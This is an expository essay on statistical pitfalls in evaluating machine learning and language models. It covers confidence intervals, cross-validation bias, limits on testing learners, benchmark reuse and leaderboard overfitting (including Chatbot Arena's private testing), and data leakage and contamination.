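A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so its score depends on chance variation in its answers as well as on which questions were chosen. Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty from varying answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More repetition would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

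Miller computes intervals with the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on the small specialised tests that are becoming common. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100 per cent. The exact interval runs from 83 to 100 per cent. In simulations with 100 questions, the approximation's 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

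They find the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer either Wilson's interval (a better approximation) or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Their main simulation favors the Bayesian method because it drew accuracies from that same uniform distribution. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

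Dependence between questions can cause much larger errors. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. His correction estimates the dependence from the test results, which works poorly if there are only a few passages.

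In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a small mathematical model's test scores vary when many problems share a template. The tests each had 100 problems, drawn from a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The usual confidence interval stayed the same width, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

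A standard formula from survey sampling explains most of this. If each source supplies *m* problems and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which makes the factor 7.7 for ten variants, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

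A test with very few sources cannot show how much sources differ. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, intervals based on resampling projects never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the usual intervals accordingly. This restored their coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent for scores that measure how often a single attempt succeeds, but coverage was still as low as 76 per cent when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

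### Bounds from the training data alone

Held-out cases cost money to label, and the learner cannot train on them. A bound computed from the training data needs no held-out cases, but it must include the ln N term because the learner used the same data to choose among N rules. For a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, N is so large that the classical bounds are vacuous, meaning that they guarantee no better accuracy than guessing.

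One remedy is to compress what the model has learned. A rule that takes C bits to write down is one of about 2^C candidates, so ln N becomes roughly C × ln 2. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) applied this to a four-billion-parameter language model that they had trained further on four kinds of task, including mathematics and programming. They compressed the changes from this training by a factor of thousands, and the model kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of ordinary training. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 points of the measured accuracy.

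This is a real advance on vacuous bounds, but it takes far more data than a held-out test to reach a similar margin. On three of the four tasks, the allowance for generalising from the training questions to new ones lowered the guarantee by 7 to 8 points, even with more than 400,000 training questions. By Hoeffding's bound, about 300 held-out questions give a margin of 7 points. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for description length disappears when the rule is chosen without using the data. Other recent bounds are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a measured loss of 7.37 bits for the small language model GPT-2, against 15.62 for random guessing. Its bound on the loss is 14.84 bits, only slightly better than guessing.

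Better proofs can't make such bounds tight in every case. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) covers any estimate of the error rate that uses only the training data, the learned rule and the class of candidates. If the class can label some set of *d* cases in every possible way and the learner has at most *d*/2 examples, the estimate must be off by about 1/8 or more for a large share of the combinations of learner and distribution.

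The 16 strings of length 4 show where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose all are equally likely, any labelling is possible, and the learner is given the labels for eight and returns a rule that fits them. Perhaps the learner was biased towards this rule from the start and the rule happens to be the target, so the rule's error rate is 0. Or perhaps the learner filled in the other eight labels at random and got half of them wrong, so the rule's error rate is 4/16. The examples and the rule can be identical in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be identical too. The best compromise is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 in both cases. A held-out test avoids this problem because it also uses the correct labels for some of the other eight strings.

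Knowing the learning algorithm helps, but only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of rules well, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. Their theorems still allow a tight bound for a particular learner on a particular kind of data, which is what Zhu and colleagues aim for. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound should say which distributions or algorithms it is meant for, and they acknowledge that other researchers may not think it important for a bound to be tight in every case.

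It may be possible to prove such assumptions about the algorithm. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from stability, the property that small changes to the training data have little effect on the learned rule. A program proves a limit on how far the learned parameters can move, and a theorem turns that limit into a bound on the expected gap between training error and true error.

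## Is the test checking the learned rule or the method that learned it?

A held-out test measures the error rate of one learned rule, but people often use it to support a claim about the learner. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a paper that says logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, performs well on some problem. The paper tested only the one rule that the method learned from one data set. A different sample would have produced a different rule, perhaps a worse one.

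There are two quantities here. One is the error rate of the rule in hand, L(h). The other is the average error rate of the rules that the learner would return from fresh samples of the same size:

R = average of L(h) over all samples of *n* examples from D.

If the learner makes random choices during training, the average also covers those.

Suppose a learner considers only the rival and the target, and returns the rival unless an example contradicts it. The examples are ten random strings of length 3. Of these strings, the two rules differ only on *aab*. About 26 per cent of samples do not contain *aab*, and from these the learner returns the rival, which has an error rate of 12.5 per cent. Otherwise it returns the target, which is never wrong. The learner's average error rate is therefore 3.3 per cent, although neither rule has that error rate.

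A buyer who will use one fixed rule needs the error rate of that rule. If the rule is the rival, it doesn't help the buyer that most samples would have produced the target. A researcher who proposes a new learner needs the average error rate across samples, because other people will run the learner on their own data. A regulator approving a fixed product needs the error rate of that product. If the maker may retrain the product every month without further approval, the regulator is in effect approving the learner, and even the average may not be enough information. In the example, an average of 3.3 per cent is compatible with the learner producing the rival one month in four.

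### How cross-validation works

A validator with few examples may not want to set many of them aside for a test. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, though never both for the same rule. The usual version, with *k* parts, works like this:

1. Shuffle the *n* examples and divide them into *k* equal parts, called folds. A common choice is *k* = 10.
2. Set the first fold aside, train the learner on the other folds, and count the mistakes that the resulting rule makes on the first fold.
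3. Do the same for every other fold, starting the learner afresh each time.
4. Divide the total number of mistakes by *n*.
5. Train the learner once more, on all *n* examples, and deliver that rule.

With 100 examples and ten folds, the validator tests ten rules, each learned from 90 examples, and then delivers an eleventh, learned from all 100, that nobody has tested. The result measures how well the learner performs with 90 examples, rather than how well the final rule performs. Using more folds brings the size of each training set closer to 100. Leave-one-out cross-validation, where every fold is a single example, brings it closest and needs the most training runs, but *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* cites earlier results suggesting that ten folds may be better for choosing among classifiers.

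Leave-one-out gives these results for the learner that chooses between the rival and the target:

| Times *aab* occurs in the ten examples | Share of samples | Rule returned | Error rate of that rule | Leave-one-out estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | rival | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.6% | target | 0% | 10% |
| 2 or more | 36.1% | target | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 3.3% | 3.8% |

When *aab* is not among the ten examples, the rival fits them all and gets a perfect result, even though it is the only bad rule. When *aab* occurs once, training on all ten examples produces the target, which makes no mistakes. But leaving *aab* out makes the learner return the rival, which gets *aab* wrong, so the target receives the worst estimate. As an estimate of the learner's error rate, the result is still right on average, since 3.8 per cent is exactly the learner's average error rate with nine examples.

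Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove a related result for least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear formula to numerical data. If the true relation is linear, with normally distributed noise of constant size, then for given inputs the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted formula's true error. This is because the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, the estimate depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the formula), and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting. Cross-validating on a second data set with the same inputs and new noise would therefore be just as informative about the original formula's error.

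The proof covers only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the error of the particular rule, and a weak one with regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. The distinction between the rule and the method stops mattering when there are many examples and few features, because the method then learns nearly the same rule from every sample.

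### A score of zero for a learner that is right half the time

Suppose a learner ignores the inputs and always predicts the class that is more common among its training examples. If the two classes are equally common in the population, any rule it returns has an accuracy of 50 per cent. But in a leave-one-out test on 50 positive and 50 negative cases, it scores 0 out of 100. Leaving out a positive case leaves 49 positive and 50 negative ones, so the learner predicts "negative" and is wrong. Leaving out a negative case makes it predict "positive", which is also wrong. A learner that always predicts the rarer class would score 100 out of 100, although its true accuracy is also 50 per cent.

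The test case is not independent of the training examples here, because removing it changes which class is more common among the rest. The estimate is still right on average. If the labels are like tosses of a fair coin, about 8 per cent of samples of 100 split evenly and give a score of zero, while the others average 54.3 per cent, which makes the overall average exactly 50 per cent. But a validator with only one sample may have one that gives a score of zero.

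Using ten folds reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the validator divides the 100 cases at random, the learner scores about 38 per cent on average, because a fold with more positive cases leaves a training set with more negative ones. If every fold contains five cases of each class, the learner scores 50 per cent.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that the effect also occurs in ordinary learners, because many of them predict values close to the average of their training data. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On random data, where no model can do better than guess, logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored 0.48.

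Their remedy is to remove a second case from each training set, chosen at random from the class the test case is not in. In the example above, this always leaves 49 cases of each class, so the learner has to guess and is right half the time. On 49 public data sets, the remedy raised the median result for logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of published medical prediction models, the gain was only 0.005 to 0.021, so the bias may be slight when a model has found a real pattern.

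### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

To put an interval around a cross-validation estimate, people often treat the *n* results as independent. But two results from the same fold come from the same rule, and two from different folds come from rules with most of their training examples in common. With ten folds and 100 examples, any two training sets share 80 of their 90 examples. The true variance of the estimate is

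a₁/*n* + (*n*/*k* − 1)a₂/*n* + (*n* − *n*/*k*)a₃/*n*,

where a₁ is the variance of a single result, a₂ the covariance of two results from the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two results from different folds. The usual calculation keeps only the first term. For 100 examples and ten folds, the three weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9, so even very small covariances matter. If every pair of results has a correlation of just 0.01, the true variance is nearly twice the calculated one.

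Estimating the covariances from the results themselves would help, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no method of estimating this variance is right on average for every distribution. The variance is the average of the squared estimate minus μ², where μ is the estimate's average. A single run provides one squared estimate, and the difficulty, roughly, is in estimating μ². Multiplying two independent results would do it, but no two results in a run of cross-validation are sure to be independent.

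Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the answer, and set the difficulty so that the best possible rule would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. They used ten-fold cross-validation to calculate intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10 per cent of the time. The intervals missed it 31 per cent of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10 per cent.

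They propose nested cross-validation, which uses more than a single run, so Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem doesn't apply. The method sets one fold aside and cross-validates on the other nine. It then trains a rule on those nine folds, tests it on the fold set aside, and compares the two error rates. It squares the difference, subtracts the part that comes from the small size of the test fold, and averages the result over many divisions of the data. This average shows how far off cross-validation tends to be. In a simulation much like the first, the new intervals missed 13 per cent of the time and the usual ones 28 per cent, though the new intervals were about 50 per cent wider. With 200 random divisions, the method takes more than 10,000 training runs.

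### Testing a learner without assumptions

Luo and Barber prove that no black-box test can reliably measure a learner's average error rate from a modest amount of data if the test has to work for every learner and every distribution. The test is given *N* examples and must estimate how a learner performs when it trains on *n* of them. It may run the learner any finite number of times, on parts of the data or on invented data, and may examine every rule the learner returns before the next run is chosen. Cross-validation is one such test.

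The validator wants to certify that the learner's average error rate R is below some threshold τ. For every learner and distribution with an average error rate of τ or more, the probability of certifying it by mistake must be at most α. Luo and Barber ask how often such a test can certify a learner that deserves it. Apart from a correction that becomes negligible when N is large, the probability is at most

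α × (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/*n*),

where R_max is the error rate of the worst possible rule. For a perfect learner, and a worst rule that is always wrong, this comes to α/(1 − τ)^(N/*n*). With α at 5 per cent, the limits are:

| Total data, as a multiple of the training size | Best chance of certifying an error rate below 50% | Best chance of certifying an error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
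| 1 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | no limit | 8.5% |
| 10 | no limit | 14% |
| 20 | no limit | 41% |
| 29 | no limit | no limit |

The validator in the first row would do almost as well if it ignored the data and certified learners at random 5 per cent of the time.

For a perfect learner, a simplified argument leads to the same formula:

1. Suppose a test certifies the perfect learner with probability *p*.
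2. Imagine a second situation in which one peculiar input, say a particular very long string, turns up now and then. It is just common enough that a sample of *n* examples contains it with probability τ.
3. The learner in this second situation behaves like the perfect one unless the peculiar input is among its training examples, in which case it returns a rule that is always wrong. Its average error rate is τ, so the test may certify it with probability at most α.
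4. All N examples lack the peculiar input with probability (1 − τ)^(N/*n*). The validator then has no way to tell the two situations apart. Inventing data does not help, because there are infinitely many inputs to try and only finitely many training runs.
5. Therefore *p* × (1 − τ)^(N/*n*) is at most α, which gives the limit.

If the loss from a single mistake has no upper limit, as when a learner predicts prices and the loss is the squared error, no amount of data raises the chance of certification above α, because one rare training set could lead to an enormous loss.

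For yes-or-no errors, a simple test comes close to the limit. The validator divides the data into separate batches of *n* + 1 examples, trains the learner on *n* of them, and tests the resulting rule on the last one. Each batch gives one independent result about the learner. The validator needs 29 held-out cases without a mistake to show at 95 per cent confidence that a single rule's error rate is below 10 per cent. Showing the same about a learner that trains on 10,000 examples takes 29 batches without a mistake, or about 290,000 examples.

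Luo and Barber's limit resembles the black-box theorem that Grieser and colleagues published in 1998. In both, a learner can go wrong just outside what the validator can check. Enough data overcomes Luo and Barber's limit, but the 1998 theorem holds whatever oracle the validator uses.

Most ordinary learners probably do not fail when they meet one peculiar input, but this knowledge does not come from the test. Luo and Barber's theorem does not apply to a validator who can justify such knowledge. They mention that average error is fairly straightforward to estimate for a simple method such as nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar stored cases. Comparing two learners is no easier than testing one. Luo and Barber treat the pair as a single learner whose error is the difference between the two, and obtain a limit of the same form.

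### Does it help if the learner is stable?

One natural assumption is that the learner is stable, meaning that removing one training example rarely changes whether its rule is right about a new case. Let β be the probability of such a change for the training example whose removal is most likely to cause one. Luo and Barber show that, for a learner that makes no random choices, the error rate of a single rule differs from the learner's average error rate by at most 2*n*β on average, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a β of one in ten million, the average gap is at most 0.2 percentage points, so a held-out test of one rule measures the learner's average error rate almost as accurately as it measures the rule's own.

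This works only because such a learner returns almost equally good rules from every sample. If the validator can assume only that β is at most 2/*n*, the limit on certification is the same as with no assumption. With 10,000 examples, that bound allows a change for one new case in 5,000, which most people would call very stable. The limit stays the same because the learner in the argument above already meets this condition. Removing an example changes its rule only if that example is the peculiar input and the sample contains no other copy, which has a probability below 1/*n*.

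Stability is also hard to establish with black-box tests. Luo and Barber cite earlier work by Kim and Barber that found similar limits on such tests. Proofs of stability exist for some learners, including nearest neighbours and methods that average many rules learned from resampled data. Luo and Barber leave open whether some other mild assumption would make testing a learner practical.

### When there is only one training run

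The largest models cost so much to train that a developer may complete only one full run. A held-out test is still valid for the resulting model, and may be all a buyer needs. But it is weak evidence that the training method is good. If the developer has also used nearly all the available data, N/*n* is close to 1, as in the first row of the table.

Several good runs are better evidence than one, but a few do not rule out a high failure rate. Suppose some share of a method's training runs would produce an unacceptable model. After one good run, we can be 95 per cent confident only that this share is at most 95 per cent. Five good runs lower the limit to 45 per cent, and it takes 29 to lower it below 10 per cent. Each run must use a fresh sample. Repeating the training on the same data with different random numbers shows how much the result depends on things like the starting values and the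 order of the examples, but not on which examples the developer happened to collect.

Differences between training runs also affect comparisons between methods. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If a researcher trains one model with each method, the models' true accuracies will differ by more than 2 points about 16 per cent of the time. A larger test would measure this difference more precisely, but it would not show that the difference came from chance in training. The error bars for language models described earlier cover the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers, but not the variation between training runs, which depends on the method. Luo and Barber describe high variability as well known even among relatively simple algorithms, and credit Nadeau and Bengio with showing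 in 2003 that ignoring variation in the training data can badly undermine conclusions about a learner.

Training many small models and extrapolating takes less work. Kadie (1995) did this in *Seer* for learners that diagnose faults and diseases, where preparing a single training case could take days. His program ran a learner repeatedly on samples of different sizes and plotted the accuracy of each learned rule as a dot. It then fitted a curve for expected accuracy at each sample size and estimated how far the dots would scatter around it. For hearing disorders, the curve predicted that 218 examples would give 78.8 per cent accuracy, and the measured accuracy was very close. It also predicted that accuracy could never exceed 86.2 per cent, however many examples the learner had.

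Small samples make the learner easier to test, because N/*n* is larger, but the test then shows only how the learner performs when trained on small samples. Dietterich pointed out in 1998, in a passage Luo and Barber quote, that conclusions about a learner depend on assuming that its performance changes smoothly with the amount of training data. A developer who extrapolates from small models to one very large run needs this assumption to hold over the whole range, and the large run provides only one data point to check it.

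## What happens when the test is reused or leaks into training?

The calculations for a held-out test assume that the rule was final before anyone saw the results. Developers often break this condition by testing one version, changing something, testing again, and keeping the version with the best score. That score is too high on average, because the best score can be partly due to luck on these particular cases.

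Suppose a developer tries 1,000 rules on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and each rule's answers are random, like coin tosses. Each rule has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and its test score varies around that with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 will score about 55 per cent on the test, but on fresh cases it will be right half the time.

Correcting for this is easy if the developer fixed the list of rules before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply Hoeffding's bound to each rule and add up the risks. The probability that any of *k* scores is off by more than ε is then at most

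2*k* × e^(−2ε²*n*).

With 1,000 test cases and 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one rule and 7.3 points for the best of 1,000 rules. Measuring all 1,000 rules to within 1 point takes about 53,000 test cases, compared with 18,400 for a single rule.

### Using scores to design the next rule

This correction fails if the developer uses earlier scores to build later rules. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that works on any competition that reports precise scores:

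1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50 per cent.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

With 1,000 test cases, a kept list is right on about 51.2 per cent of them. These small advantages add up when the lists vote, but their combined answer is still a random guess on any case outside the test.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
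|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

Honest developers can do something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 features, none related to the answers. The analyst picked features that correlated with the answer in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule scored over 63 per cent on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. Checking each feature on the held-out cases, even as a precaution, lets those cases influence the rule they will later test, and cross-validating the correlations would not have prevented this.

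Adaptive choice is worse because many more rules could come out at the end. With a fixed list of 1,000 rules, the test has to be reliable for only those 1,000. An adaptive developer's final rule depends on all the earlier scores. On a test of 1,000 cases, each score can take 1,001 values, so 1,000 scores can come out in more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways, and each could lead to a different rule. The bound is useless with that number in place of *k*.

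Testing the final rule on fresh cases solves the problem, but a developer who keeps changing the rule needs a new test each time. Two methods published in 2015 let developers reuse a single test more times by limiting what they can learn from it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method is called Thresholdout. Developers may do anything they like with the training data, but only a program can see the held-out cases. When a developer asks how accurate a rule is, the program does the following:

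1. It computes the rule's score on the training data and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a rule scores 95 per cent in training and 94 per cent on the held-out cases, the program returns 95. If the held-out score is 80 per cent, the program returns a number close to 80 and reduces the budget by one. It also adds noise to the threshold.

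The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database while revealing little about any individual in it. With the noise, changing any one held-out case would barely change the probability of each reply, so developers can't learn enough about particular cases to fit their rules to them.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reply given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the rule's true accuracy, however the developer chooses the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as only a limited number of the questions expose a misleading training score.

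This protection makes the replies less precise than ordinary scores, and a larger budget requires more held-out cases. The constants in the proof are also very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a margin of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires about 70 million held-out cases, while a fixed list of 1,000 rules requires about 2,100. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. Their simulation used looser settings with 10,000 held-out cases, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 per cent. When they made 20 of the features informative, the analyst could still find a good rule.

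### The Ladder

A competition needs less than this, because a leaderboard only has to show each team's best result so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses this fact. It works with error rates and a step size η:

1. Compute the error rate of each new submission.
2. If it is lower than the published error rate by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old error rate again.

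With a step of 1 point, submissions with error rates of 20.0, 19.6, 18.7 and 18.9 per cent would appear as 20, 20, 19 and 19. A participant can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse, which is the kind of information the voting attack relies on.

The published figure can fall only about 1/η times, so far fewer histories are possible. With a step of 5 points, 1,000 submissions can produce at most about 10¹⁰⁸ histories instead of 10³⁰⁰⁰. That is few enough for Hoeffding's bound to be useful again if the test has several thousand cases.

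Blum and Hardt prove that, for any number *k* of submissions scored on *n* test cases, the published figure stays within roughly (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate among them. No method can guarantee a margin smaller than about (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2), even when the submissions are fixed in advance. As with Thresholdout, the proven margin is wide, at about 22 percentage points for 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, even with the best choice of η.

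The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack on 4,000 cases against a version of the Ladder that uses a statistical test to set its own step size. The bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of the random lists, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original scoring.

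The Ladder gives participants no credit for small improvements, even real ones. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. Participants can also open several accounts to get more feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

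### Less harm than expected

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, uses a simpler safeguard. It scores submissions on one part of the test data for the public ranking during a competition, and on another part for the final ranking. In a contest about the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to semi-automatic adjustments the team made to raise its public score.

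Such falls seem to be uncommon. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that the two scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

Image recognition provided a longer test of the same question. For years, researchers compared their models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. ImageNet's organisers never released the answers to the official test. Papers therefore report scores on 50,000 validation images whose answers are public (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Developers could test their models on those images as often as they liked.

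Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new pictures that matched the originals as closely as possible and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 per cent. A larger follow-up study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeated the process used to build each data set and found accuracy drops of 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet.

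The pattern across models suggests that years of reuse did not cause these drops. If developers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have improved less on the new pictures than on the old. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was probably not the cause, and attributed the drops to small differences between the old and new pictures. A modest amount of overfitting that affected every model equally is still possible, since it would lower all the new scores without changing the order.

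Blum and Hardt had already suggested why reuse might do little damage. Someone who only checks whether a new version clearly beats the previous best is in effect using the Ladder. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 similar models have fewer chances of a lucky score than 1,000 independent ones. Both explanations depend on how people behaved in the competitions and image research of the 2010s, and neither would apply if someone set out to exploit the test.

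### Twenty-seven private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. New questions arrive every day, so developers can't memorise the test, but they can still choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies tested many versions in private and published only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

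To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. This supports their point that a developer can gain from a second try, but it doesn't show how large the gain usually is. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

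*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the advantage of choosing the best of many versions, but gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52 per cent of decided votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent.

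Part of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates a lucky score from a real difference between versions, and argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to treat the versions as equally good. LMArena is right that fresh votes will correct a lucky score, but they won't remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena users like best. A company that tested 27 versions will still have that advantage over one that tested a single version, and the version users prefer may not be better at anything else.

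LMArena also denied favouring large companies, and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" until the published model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would keep every score public.

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions it would take to undermine a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions have the same effect as between 5 and 19 independent tries. Yang and Chen also applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even assuming there were no hidden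 versions, only three of the leads were statistically significant.

Choosing the top entry from a public ranking also inflates its score, even if every developer submitted only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, found the winner on those tasks, and measured how far its score exceeded its score on the full set. Scaled to 500 tasks, the correction lowered the two joint leaders' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. Of the 173 models, 13 were in a top group whose order the test couldn't reliably determine. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than the 0.9-point correction.

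### Leakage in ordinary studies

A test can also fail because information about its cases reached the learner during training. Researchers call this leakage, and it often happens by accident during data preparation. The same patient may appear in both the training and the test set, or a researcher may select features using all the data before splitting it. Sometimes an input reveals the answer, as when the inputs to a program meant to predict a disease include the drug prescribed to treat it.

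Test items that duplicate training examples can greatly inflate a learner's score. In Dötsch and colleagues' experiment with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, a learner that only stored its examples would have scored close to 100 per cent if the test strings had all been as short as those in training.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting around 300 papers. This count includes only known cases, so it doesn't show what share of all studies have the problem. They also reanalysed studies that had used complex models to predict civil wars. After they corrected the errors, those models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

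### Contamination in language models

Contamination occurs when the training data includes test cases or their answers. It is hard to avoid with language models because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people publish and discuss benchmarks.

Suppose a test consists of 100 different strings of length 10, and all the answers leak into the training data. A learner that memorises them and follows the rival on all other strings will score 100 per cent on the test. On 100 other strings of the same length it will get about 23 right, because the rival is wrong on 77 per cent of them. The leaked test can't distinguish this learner from one that has found the target.

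One way to look for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Only people who have the data can do this, and most developers don't share it. The search also misses translations, paraphrases and copies with the names or numbers changed. In the string example, a leaked copy of the test with *x* and *y* in place of *a* and *b* would share no text with the original but would reveal every answer. A match may also be harmless, as when a question quotes a famous speech that occurs in thousands of documents, none of which contains the answer.

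Another method, which needs no access to the training data, is to write a new test of the same kind and difficulty and compare each model's scores on the two. A lower score on the new test suggests that the model had seen the old one. But scores also fell on the rebuilt image tests, probably because the new pictures were slightly harder. Including models that finished training before the old test existed helps, because if their scores also fall, the new test is harder. Small effects are difficult to detect this way. If a model scores about 80 per cent, each test needs roughly 1,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point drop. The new test may also leak once someone publishes it.

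A validator can also use questions written after the model's training ended, such as problems from a recent programming contest. This works only if the reported cutoff date is right, and developers may keep training a model after the date they announce. A new question can also be an old one in different words, and a model that can search the web may find the answer during the test. If a model scores worse on questions written after its cutoff, the earlier questions may have leaked into training, but the later ones may also be harder. Leakage is a more convincing explanation if several models with different cutoffs each start to do worse at their own cutoff.

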